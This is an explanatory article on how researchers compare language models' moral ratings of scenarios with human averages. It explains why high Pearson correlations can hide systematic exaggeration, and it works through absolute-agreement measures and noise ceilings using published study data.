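# How closely language models' moral ratings match those of human participants, and what pretraining contributes

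## How people's and models' moral ratings of the same cases are compared

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Psychologists and AI researchers now test these models on moral questions much as psychologists have long tested people. They present a short description of what someone did, ask how bad or good it was, and record the answer as a number. People have already rated many of the same descriptions, so researchers can compare the model's ratings with human ones case by case. Later work keeps returning to a 2023 paper by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* reported a correlation of 0.95 between the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and average human ratings of 464 scenarios. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how both sets of ratings were produced and what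 a correlation measures.

### Vignettes and human norms

Psychologists call the descriptions vignettes, scenarios or items. Some are a paragraph or longer, and others are a single sentence, such as "Person X closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in." This example comes from a set of 160 statements that Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues published in *Impression formation stimuli* (2022) for researchers who study how people form impressions of each other. Dillion and colleagues also used statements from this set.

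Mickelberg and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rated 40 statements, and each statement received 100 ratings. For the moral question, participants rated how bad or good the behavior was on a scale from -4 (very morally bad) through 0 (neutral) to 4 (very morally good). The 100 ratings of the elevator sentence have a standard deviation of 1.64 and an average of -2.08, which is the human norm for that item.

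The standard deviation measures how far individual ratings typically fall from the average. Dividing it by the square root of the number of raters gives the uncertainty in the average, here about 0.16 points, so the norm is fairly steady. When Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) put the same sentence to a new group of Americans in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, the average was -2.36. Their scale ran from "extremely unethical" to "extremely ethical", and the change of labels or chance differences in who signed up could easily explain the gap. Such variation matters when a model misses a norm by two or three tenths of a point.

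The standard deviation also shows how much people disagree. Setting fire to a community hall at night scored -3.67 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so raters nearly agreed. Forgiving a partner who had been cheating for two years scored 1.02 with a standard deviation of 1.95. Its ratings ranged over much of the scale, so a model that returned exactly 1.02 would match the norm but not many of the individual raters.

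A nine-point scale is more complicated than a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong", but it also records how wrong people think an act is. Dillion and colleagues point out that most people would call both murder and lying immoral, though they think murder is far worse.

### Getting a rating out of a model

Human participants can follow instructions to rate a case, but whether a model can depends on its training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. They then usually train it further to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer, or reason step by step. Chatbots have had this further training, and will generally reply with a number when given the elevator sentence and asked for a rating from -4 to 4. A base model only continues the text, so it may follow a survey question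 with another survey question. Researchers therefore write a prompt that a rating would naturally follow, often by starting with a few rated examples (a few-shot prompt), and then read off the probability the model gives to each possible answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) scored models this way on multiple-choice opinion questions, rescaling the probabilities of the listed options so that they added up to one.

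Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, did it with both versions of one model, Gemma 4 12B, on questions about a whistleblower's motives. They told the tuned version to reply with a single number from 1 to 6. The base version got four example ratings from an unrelated survey and a prompt that broke off after "Rating (1-6):". If p(k) is the probability that the next token is the digit k, the model's rating is the weighted average

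$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} k\,p(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} p(k)}$$

The denominator of the fraction is the share of the model's predicted probability that falls on ratings. In check prompts it was 1.00 for the tuned version and between 0.73 and 0.91 for the base version. The base version's ratings were also closer together. Its ratings for texts that stated a motive outright and texts that stated its opposite differed by at most half a point, compared with more than two points for the tuned version. Another method is to set aside the answer and use a simple classifier (a probe) to detect some property in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. It is worth trying more than one method because a base model's poor answer to a direct question is weak evidence that it lacks the information. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*,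 Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked four base models whether everyday moral claims were true or false. The models did worse than their chatbot versions, and one barely beat chance. The researchers then searched, without human labels, for the set of true-or-false labels that best predicted one another according to the base model. Those labels were right at least 81% of the time for every model.

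### Pearson's r on five items

With two lists of ratings in hand, most researchers start with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. Call the human norm for item i x_i and the model's rating y_i, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the two lists over all n items. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

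The numerator grows when people and the model both rate an item above their own averages. The denominator adjusts for the spread of each set of ratings, which keeps r between -1 and 1.

Schröder and colleagues published the average ratings that people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chatbot model, gave to 30 items on the -4 to 4 scale. The formula can be applied to these averages.

| Act | People (x) | Model (y) | x - x̄ | y - ȳ | Product |
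|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a crying baby until it has brain damage | -3.49 | -4.00 | -3.11 | -3.26 | 10.14 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor | -2.36 | -3.47 | -1.98 | -2.73 | 5.41 |
| Whipping a pony for breaking out of its pen | -1.96 | -3.58 | -1.58 | -2.84 | 4.49 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 | 2.94 | 4.44 | 13.05 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.74 | 4.38 | 16.38 |

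The average rating is -0.38 for people and -0.74 for the model. Multiplying the two ratings' distances from these averages for each case, then adding up the products, gives 49.47. The squared distances add up to 38.72 for people and 65.04 for the model, and the square root of 38.72 × 65.04 is 50.18. Dividing 49.47 by 50.18 gives a correlation of r = 0.99.

### Order, numbers and response to change

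The ratings agree almost perfectly by this measure, but the model's rating is more extreme than the human one for every act in the table. The average difference is 0.93 points, on a scale where neutral is 4 points from the worst possible act. The model also orders some acts differently. People rated closing the elevator worse than whipping the pony, while the model rated whipping the pony worse, and it reversed the order of the two good acts too. These differences barely lower r because the large gap between the bad acts and the good ones dominates the sums used to calculate it.

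Studies in this field often combine three questions that should be answered separately: whether the model ranks the cases in the same order as people do, whether it gives them the same numerical ratings, and whether its ratings change as people's do when a case is altered.

Pearson's r mostly measures whether models and people put the cases in the same order, and it does so only roughly, as the swapped pairs show. It doesn't measure whether their ratings are equal, since adding a point to every model rating, or doubling them all, leaves r unchanged. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats too high. Its readings correlate perfectly with those of an accurate monitor but never match them. A constant error like this is harmless to a psychologist who wants to know which of two vignettes people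 will find worse, but it would mislead one who wants to know whether people find an act mildly or gravely wrong. Only a measure of absolute agreement would detect it.

Testing whether a model's ratings change as people's do when a detail of a case changes requires a different experiment, because no statistic computed on a fixed list of cases can show this. Schröder and colleagues changed one word in the elevator sentence so that the door closed on an elderly mosquito. The average human rating rose from -2.36 to 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from -3.47 to -3.28. The model had rated the original sentence somewhat more harshly than the average person did, but it still condemned the new act, which people on balance approved of. Conversely, a model that rated every case a point too severely would get the ratings wrong but could still shift them by the right amount whenever a detail changed.

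### What evaluations usually measure

Most studies so far check whether models reach the expected verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts on cases. Fifty-two (75%) scored the models against a reference standard, ranging from crowd workers' labels to experts' opinions. Twenty-eight (41%) measured consistency, meaning whether a model judges similar cases alike or gives the same answer when asked twice. This comes closest to testing whether models respond to changed details as people do, though a perfectly consistent model can still ignore a change that matters to people. Ten (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, regardless of the reference answer.

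These shares cover a wider field than the rating studies, since many of the 52 papers mark a model's answers right or wrong, without a rating scale or a correlation coefficient (r). The survey also left out papers that dealt narrowly with a model's moral or cultural identity. Still, it gives a fair idea of the field's usual methods. It also found that 66 of the 69 papers used fixed sets of test cases, which may already be in newer models' training data.

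Snoswell and colleagues object to treating human verdicts as ground truth. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems of any complexity. Combining many people's judgments into one answer key requires a rule, different rules give different keys, and there is no neutral way to choose the rule. The combined judgments may even contradict each other. Snoswell and colleagues would rather assess whether a model stays within the range of defensible verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats like cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

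The objection is strong against anyone who takes agreement with human ratings as a sign that the model is morally right. It is much weaker against a psychologist who only wants to predict what people will say, because the human ratings are then the target, whether or not they are correct. Part of the objection still applies to the psychologist, because the mean is only one of several ways to combine ratings. For an item like the forgiven partner, where ratings vary widely, comparing the model with the median or the full spread of answers would be a different test.

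### Pretraining, tuning or both

When a tuned chatbot's moral ratings correlate highly with human norms, the agreement could come from pretraining, tuning or both. Pretraining text contains a vast amount of praise and blame, so a model that learns to predict it could pick up what people tend to condemn without anyone intending it to. The text may also include published tables of norms. Tuning could contribute too, because human raters reward some answers over others and developers have views about what a chatbot should say on moral matters. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that most studies have used tuned models because they are easy to obtain and prompt.

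There are hints that pretraining contributes a good deal to the match between models' and people's moral ratings. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the base models already had internal structure separating kinds of moral concern, which tuning rearranged. Binz and colleagues found that tuning made models slightly worse, on the whole, at predicting what people do in psychology experiments, most of them unrelated to morality. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) took a model with open training data, OLMo-2-32B, and retrieved the training documents that matched its moral answers in English. Of these documents, 96.4% came from pretraining data and 2.8% from tuning data. The 96.4% is weaker evidence than it seems, because pretraining data is so much larger than tuning data that most matches would probably come from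 it anyway, and a small amount of tuning text can change a model's behavior a lot.

A cleaner test is to compare a base model with its own tuned version on the same vignettes, but the prompt can affect the ratings. If a base model compresses all its ratings toward the middle, as Gemma's base model did, its correlation with human ratings (r) need not fall, because r ignores scale. The raw ratings of the two versions would still differ sharply, and a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a clumsy prompt for a moral difference.

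## Studies that correlate model ratings with human averages

### The 464 scenarios

Dillion and colleagues initially doubted that a language model could reproduce human moral judgments. To test this, they gathered 464 scenarios that people had already rated for five published papers. Clifford and colleagues (2015) wrote short descriptions of acts, each meant to violate one kind of moral value, such as fairness or loyalty. Cook and Kuhn (2021) asked how people judge off-duty misbehavior, such as yelling at a server. Effron (2022) tested whether misdeeds like stealing a parking space seem less unethical to people who encounter them repeatedly. Grizzard and colleagues (2021) studied how audiences judge characters in stories. The remaining scenarios came from Mickelberg and colleagues, whose set also includes good acts, such as saving someone from an oncoming car.

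The model was text-davinci-003, one of several that OpenAI called GPT-3.5. Each prompt contained an instruction, four rated examples and the scenario to rate. *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, an online essay that reproduces the prompt, explains that the four examples were drawn at random from a pool of 16. All 16 were Mickelberg statements that Dillion and colleagues had kept out of the 464. The examples could therefore show the model how people use the scale without revealing the human rating of any scenario it had to rate. Mickelberg and colleagues published 160 statements, so at most 144 of the 464 scenarios were theirs and at least 320 came from the other four papers.

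The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at r = 0.95, so a straight line fitted to the model's ratings would account for about 90% of the variance in the human averages (0.95² ≈ 0.90). Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the responses "correlated 95% with human ones", which a reader could easily misread to mean that the model gave the human answer 95% of the time.

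Within the Mickelberg statements, Dillion and colleagues also compared the model's ratings with the average ratings of each gender and of several age groups. Every correlation was above 0.93. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that a model can stand in for a particular group, because they may largely reflect how much the groups agreed about these statements. If one set of model ratings correlates at 0.93 with both the men's averages and the women's, those averages must correlate with each other at 0.73 or more. Dillion and colleagues warn that most models poorly capture the views of Americans over 65 and of highly religious people. They add that any one model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to collapse a range of human opinions into the most common one.

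The article also compares the 0.95 correlation with two earlier results. Older language models had predicted people's ratings of acts as immoral or not immoral with a correlation of 0.79. But the two figures come from different scenarios and answer formats, and the format can greatly affect a correlation. If ratings follow a bell curve and a researcher splits them at the midpoint into "wrong" and "not wrong", the new labels correlate with the original ratings at only about 0.80. The rise from 0.79 to 0.95 therefore doesn't measure how much models improved. GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, a language model specialized in moral judgment, but the article gives no score for Delphi.

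### Had the model seen the answers?

A model whose training text included the published ratings could reproduce them from memory. Dillion and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the opening of a scenario and comparing its continuation with the original. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, the continuations differed, and the researchers took this as evidence that the scenarios were not in the training data.

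The check would catch a model that could recite the scenarios, but it is less good at catching one that had seen a scenario with its rating and retained only a rough sense of how bad people thought the act was. The papers' dates help a little. Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a support answer that repeats OpenAI's list of models, dates the GPT-3.5 series' training text to before the last quarter of 2021. The correlations above 0.93 come from Mickelberg and colleagues' statements, whose ratings were published in 2022. Someone may have posted the ratings online earlier, or OpenAI may have used newer text in tuning, but a memorized table seems an unlikely explanation for those correlations. Clifford and colleagues' vignettes had been public since 2015, so the dates offer no such reassurance about them.

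### Features that are easy to see

Dillion and colleagues suggest that language models may match human moral ratings so closely because moral judgments are unusually easy to predict. In their view, these judgments depend heavily on a few features that a scenario usually states outright: someone acts intentionally, the act causes damage, and the victim is vulnerable. One of the 464 scenarios conveys all three in a single sentence, in which a person pushes an amputee in front of a train because the amputee made them uncomfortable.

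On this account, models should do worse when a scenario sets one moral intuition against another, and Dillion and colleagues point to two cases that fit. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suggest that the first case pits team loyalty against good sportsmanship, and the second direct harm against protecting one's comrades and country. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the results. A proper test would sort the scenarios by how much conflict they contain before comparing the ratings. It would also help to vary one feature at a time, as Schröder and colleagues did when they replaced the elderly neighbor with a mosquito.

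The disagreement about coaches seems to belong to a wider pattern. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of Clifford and colleagues' vignettes to 21 models from six developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Their ratings put the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as those of a national sample of Americans. But the models were more lenient than people about disloyalty, defying authority, and acts that people find degrading or disgusting, and more severe about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty. The largest gap was for disloyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

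For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with the honesty that developers deliberately train into their models, but did not test this. The experiment can't show whether the gap arises in pretraining or tuning, and it relies on a single sample of human raters.

Dillion and colleagues called the correlation "just one anecdote" and made no strong claims about how far models' judgments resemble people's. They thought models could help researchers try out hypotheses and pilot new questions, but that a model's results should shift a scientist's beliefs only slightly. Kurt Gray, one of the four researchers, told Axios that a model's answers are human responses "somehow averaged in a very opaque way", with room for distortion at every stage.

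### What kind of model text-davinci-003 was

The name GPT-3.5 covers both base and tuned models, so it matters which one produced the 0.95 correlation. In the list that Microsoft repeats, code-davinci-002 is the base model, text-davinci-002 is an "InstructGPT" model built on it (OpenAI's name for models tuned to follow instructions), and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) supports this classification, since it describes the replacement for text-davinci-003 as an InstructGPT-style model with similar training and lists the base models separately.

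Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes how OpenAI tuned text-davinci-003. Human graders compared outputs from a model. A second program, called a reward model, learned from these comparisons to predict which outputs graders would prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust text-davinci-003 so that the reward model would score its outputs highly.

Human graders' approval had therefore shaped the model, which could have affected its moral ratings even if the graders never rated a moral vignette. So the 0.95 correlation is not direct evidence about base models.

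Dillion and colleagues do not report running code-davinci-002 on the same scenarios, although it was the obvious comparison and the prompt, which included rated examples, would have suited it. Nobody can now repeat the original test through OpenAI's service, because OpenAI scheduled text-davinci-003 for retirement on January 4, 2024.

### New sentences, new ratings

The surest way to stop a model from repeating published ratings is to write new items and collect new ratings. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) did this for 17 acts in *Value Entanglement*. Seven are good (donating a kidney to a stranger, adopting three orphaned siblings), seven are bad (selling counterfeit cancer medication, taking credit for a colleague's work), and three are neutral (such as taking the elevator instead of the stairs). They wrote each act in four versions, from correct English to sentences with four or more errors,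 for a total of 68 sentences.

Native English speakers rated the sentences from -10 (very morally wrong) to 10 (very morally virtuous), and each average comes from 41 raters. In correct English, the sentence about the kidney donor scored 9.05 and the one about the seller of fake medication scored -8.14. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters, without any rated examples. They rated random batches of ten sentences, a hundred times over, so that each sentence appeared alongside different ones.

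Cho and colleagues report correlations for 34 models. The lowest was 0.91, for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 2.5 7B had correlations of 0.97, three models had 0.99, and the other 28 had 0.98.

The broken grammar was a useful control. It hardly affected people's moral ratings. The kidney donor scored 9.53 in a version with several mistakes, slightly more than in the correct one. The models' moral ratings were also almost unrelated to grammar. Some sentences were so garbled ("I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes") that they probably hadn't appeared in any model's training data, and the ratings still followed what the sentences meant. The paper mainly studied the reverse effect, of morality on grammar ratings. Several models gave lower grammar ratings to well-formed sentences that described immoral acts, and Cho and colleagues looked for the cause in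 the models' internal activations.

A model that finished training before anyone had written these sentences can't have memorized them or their ratings. This makes it much harder to argue that high correlations in general come from leaked tables of norms. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.97 on the new sentences but, it seems, only 0.92 on Dillion and colleagues' older scenarios, which Cho and colleagues also used. If memorized ratings explained the agreement, one would expect higher scores on the older scenarios, though the comparison isn't clean because the two sets differ in difficulty.

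However, the newly worded sentences describe familiar kinds of act, so a model could get these ratings right because its training text included thousands of similar judgments of organ donors and of people who steal from patients. The result would still be evidence that models absorb common moral opinion from text, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can work out what people would think of an unfamiliar kind of act. Later models may also be trained on the sentences themselves, because Cho and colleagues printed them all in their paper.

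A bigger limitation is how easy the set is. There are only 17 different acts, and most are plainly good or plainly bad. Suppose human ratings averaged 8 for the seven good acts, 0 for the three neutral ones and -8 for the seven bad ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Now take a rater that could only sort acts into good, neutral and bad, and gave every act in a group the same number. The variance between the groups is 64 × 14/17, or 52.7, and the variance within them is 4, so this crude rater would reach

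$$r = \sqrt{\frac{52.7}{52.7 + 4}} = 0.96$$

The figures are invented, but the published averages suggest they are roughly realistic. A correlation of 0.98 on such a set shows that a model can tell heroism from crime, and perhaps a little more, but it can't show much about finer distinctions. It also barely distinguishes a small model that runs on an ordinary computer from the largest commercial ones.

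### Everyday behavior

A set with more middling cases is a harder test. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used one that crosses 37 behaviors with 15 settings, for 555 combinations such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. About 40 Americans had rated how appropriate each one was, from 0 to 9. These are judgments of manners more than morals. The method is the same, except that the models were prompted to estimate the average American rating instead of giving their own.

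The results were close to the 2023 figure. GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91% of the variance in the human averages (a correlation of about 0.95) and Claude Sonnet 4's for 82% (about 0.91). GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89%, slightly less than GPT-5's, but were closer to the human averages, missing them by 0.68 points on a typical item compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.

GPT-4.5's estimates were also closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. Whether this comparison is fair is debatable, because the participants gave their own ratings and were not asked to guess what others would say. A person with unusual tastes could know the norm and still give ratings further from the average than the model's estimates. Strimling and colleagues consider the comparison fair because they think that a person who rates appropriateness is reporting a shared norm, but they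 acknowledge the mismatch and propose giving people and models the same prediction task.

Models from rival companies tend to be wrong in the same direction. People rated reading in church as fairly appropriate, with an average of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also guessed too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people pictured hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5's estimate reflected someone ignoring the service. Across all 555 items, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging several models would cancel out less error than averaging independent raters.

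### Which generations the evidence covers

Cho and colleagues provide item-level moral ratings for 34 models, including some released in 2026. The ratings correlate with human averages at 0.99 for GPT-5.4 and at 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. All 34 models are tuned, so these correlations, like the 2023 result, don't show what pretraining contributes.

Other work from 2026 either measures something else or uses slightly older models. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared verdict labels instead of ratings. On 88% to 89% of items, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as most human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, between January and April. Its method needed the probability of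 each possible next token, so it excluded Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities, and ran the other models without step-by-step reasoning.

The newest models with published item-level ratings therefore date from the spring of 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.4 nano, one of the three models that reached a correlation of 0.99, in April 2027 and recommends a GPT-6 model in its place. No comparable ratings from GPT-6 models seem to have been published yet. The 2026 correlations are also all based on the same 17 acts. The most recent models tested on the larger and more varied sets used by Kirgis and by Strimling and colleagues are from 2025.

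## What a high correlation leaves out

### Fifty-two gaps in sixty situations

A second study has since compared text-davinci-003, the model behind the 0.95 correlation, with human raters. Matthew Grizzard, whose work on story characters had supplied some of the original 464 scenarios, led the study, which was published in *Scientific Reports*. He and his colleagues compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the predictions again correlated highly with the human ratings, but ChatGPT's rating clearly differed from the human average in 52 of the 60 situations.

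ChatGPT's ratings mostly differed from people's in consistent directions. It tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good acts as better. It also rated neutral acts as better, which exaggeration alone wouldn't explain, because a neutral act has little goodness or badness to exaggerate.

The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this difference may arise because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere between two points on a scale, while a single whole-number answer can't. Still, with nine scores for 60 situations, nearly seven situations share each score on average, and the ratings don't show which of the tied situations people would find worst.

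With enough raters, even a small gap between a model's ratings and the human averages can be statistically clear. Schröder and colleagues randomly assigned 374 people to rate either 30 original statements or reworded versions, so about 187 people rated each original. The uncertainty in an average is therefore a little over a tenth of a point, and a difference of about a quarter of a point is hard to attribute to chance. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differ clearly from the human averages on 27 of the 30 original statements, even though the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.99. Most of these gaps are much larger than a quarter of a point.

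### Shifts and stretches

Shifting all of a model's ratings by a constant or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the correlation r unchanged. If we replace each rating y with a + by, where b is positive, the average becomes a + bȳ, and a rating's distance from the average becomes b(y - ȳ). The constant a drops out, and b cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of r.

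The heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats too high is an example of a shift. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* gives an example of a stretch, in which calipers pinch a fold of skin and measure two layers of fat at once, doubling every reading.

Models also exaggerate in this way when they choose between options instead of rating them. The Moral Machine experiment asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers measure each preference as a difference in probability, such as how much more often people spare humans than animals, averaged over the other details of the crash. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, the difference was 0.6 for people and over 0.9 for GPT-4 models, both for sparing humans over animals and for sparing larger groups over smaller ones. For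 the sex of the potential victims, it was 0.1 for people and 0.4 for the models. The GPT-4 models' preferences usually ran in the same direction as people's, with one small reversal on physical fitness, but were much stronger. A correlation between the two lists of preferences would mostly reflect the shared direction.

### Measuring whether the numbers match

The simplest measure of absolute agreement is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the model's rating and the human norm:

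$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|y_i - x_i\right|$$

It is in the same units as the ratings, which run from -4 to 4. For GPT-4o-mini on Schröder and colleagues' 30 original statements, it is 0.89 points.

Taking the absolute value of y - x keeps errors in opposite directions from canceling. GPT-4o-mini rated nearly all the bad acts too low and nearly all the good ones too high, so its average signed difference from people is only -0.15. Signed differences are still useful for showing the direction of the error. Kirgis averaged them separately for each kind of violation, so a gap in one direction on disloyalty could not cancel a gap in the other direction on cruelty.

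Another common measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989. Write s_x and s_y for the standard deviations of the two lists across items, and s_xy for their covariance, the average product of the paired distances from the mean. Then

$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2} = r \times \frac{2s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

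*A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* gives the second form of Lin's coefficient, which is Pearson's r multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor equals 1 when the two lists have the same average and the same spread, and shrinks as they differ in either. In *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*, Schwen and Rueschenbaum (2018) give a made-up example in which two series follow a straight line but have different values. Pearson's r is 0.948, but Lin's coefficient is 0.459. When the two series nearly coincide, both coefficients are about 0.97.

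For GPT-4o-mini and the 30 statements, the covariance is 10.79, the two variances are 8.33 for people and 14.23 for the model, and the averages differ by 0.15. Lin's coefficient is therefore

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 \times 10.79}{8.33 + 14.23 + 0.02} = 0.96$$

The model's ratings were off by almost a point on a typical item. Lin's coefficient is lower than the correlation of 0.99, but it is still high enough to give most readers false reassurance. Like r, it measures errors relative to the spread of the ratings, which is very large here because each of the 30 statements describes something clearly good or clearly bad.

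### What happens when the good and bad acts are separated

*Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* also warns that a wider range of cases in the sample raises the correlation, even if the errors stay the same size. Researchers can widen the range on purpose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human raters with models acting as judges on 300 samples of chatbot behavior, chosen from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the models' scores. The paper cautions that this choice raises its agreement statistics. The correlations for single samples still ranged from only 0.14 for how deferential a chatbot was to 0.60 for how guarded it was.

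A list of moral scenarios that includes both heroism and cruelty has the same advantage. Schröder and colleagues published the human and GPT-4o-mini averages for all 30 original statements, so the effect can be measured. People rated 14 of the acts negatively on average and 16 positively. Schröder and colleagues report only the overall correlation. The other figures in this table come from applying the formulas to each group separately.

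| | All 30 acts | 14 bad acts | 16 good acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0.56 | -0.09 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.96 | 0.05 | -0.03 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| Pairs of acts in the same order as people's | 334 of 435 | 56 of 91 | 54 of 120 |

The correlation is moderate among the bad acts and essentially absent among the good ones. The last row of the table shows how often the model's ratings correctly identify which of two acts people rated higher. They do so for all 224 pairs of one good and one bad act, but do no better than chance when both acts are good.

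The overall correlation is so high because the gap between good and bad acts accounts for 98% of the variance in the human averages. A rater that gave every good act one number and every bad act another would correlate with the human averages at 0.992, compared with 0.991 for GPT-4o-mini. Schröder and colleagues report 0.97 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.99 for each of the other three models they tested, so none of the four clearly does better than that two-number rater.

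GPT-4o-mini's ratings also cluster at the ends of the scale. It gave -4 in all ten runs to three quite different acts: shaking a baby until it has brain damage, executing surrendering enemy troops, and eating pizza off a dead body at a morgue. The human averages were -3.49, -2.49 and -2.82, a full point's difference between the first two. The model's ratings for the 14 bad acts run from -4 to -3.47, while the human averages run from -3.49 to -1.96, so the ranges overlap by only 0.02. Lin's coefficient falls to 0.05 for the bad acts because the two sets of ratings differ by 1.11 points on average, which is small relative to the spread across all the acts but large relative to the spread among the bad ones.

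The correlations within the bad and good acts are imprecise because they are based on only 14 and 16 acts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.84 for the bad acts and from -0.56 to 0.42 for the good acts, so either true correlation could be fairly high, and the one for the good acts could be negative. One good act, giving someone a coat when it was cold, has a mean rating of 3.04 over the model's ten runs and a standard deviation of 2.47. Those numbers would fit nine ratings near 3.8 and one of about -4, which looks like a slip. Leaving this act out changes the correlation for the good acts only from -0.09 to -0.06.

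The human averages also vary much less within each group, with a standard deviation of 2.94 for all 30 acts but 0.45 for the bad ones and 0.31 for the good ones. When the range shrinks this much, errors of a few tenths of a point are enough to lower any rater's correlation sharply. So the 0.99 for the whole set was not evidence of fine discrimination, and the drop to 0.56 for the bad acts doesn't show that the model is worse at rating them. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and Schröder and colleagues picked these statements partly because changing a word or two could reverse their meaning. Results might be considerably better with a larger model or a list with more middling acts.

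### How much the human averages can be trusted

Low correlations within each group could reflect uncertainty in the human averages rather than a failing of the models. If the differences among the bad acts were mostly chance, no model could predict them. Psychologists call this limit a noise ceiling.

Think of each human average as the value that a very large sample would give, plus an error due to the particular people who took part. If an item's ratings have standard deviation s and m people rated it, the error has a variance of s²/m. The reliability of the averages is the share of the variance between items that isn't due to this error:

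$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } s^2/m}{\text{variance of the item averages}}$$

Even if a model's ratings exactly matched the averages that a very large sample of participants would give, their expected correlation with the observed averages would be only the square root of the observed averages' reliability.

With about 187 raters per statement, the error variance for the bad acts averages 3.32/187, or 0.018. The average ratings have a variance of 0.203, so their reliability is 1 - 0.018/0.203 = 0.91, and the ceiling on r, the highest correlation a perfect model could be expected to reach, is 0.96. For the good acts, the reliability is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94. Noise of this size could therefore lower a perfect model's correlation to about 0.95, still far above 0.56 and -0.09. The ceiling for the bad acts would fall to 0.56 only if each average came from about eight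 people.

Dividing a correlation by its ceiling estimates what it would be with unlimited human raters. For the bad acts, this raises the correlation from 0.56 to 0.59. Randomness in the model's answers has little effect, because its ratings of the bad acts hardly varied from run to run. The wide confidence intervals show that the weak correlations within groups could still be due to which acts were on the list, but noisy human ratings don't explain them.

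Across all 30 acts, the noise ceiling is above 0.99, because the error in each act's average rating is tiny compared with the difference in ratings between good and bad acts.

### Whether recalibration solves the problem

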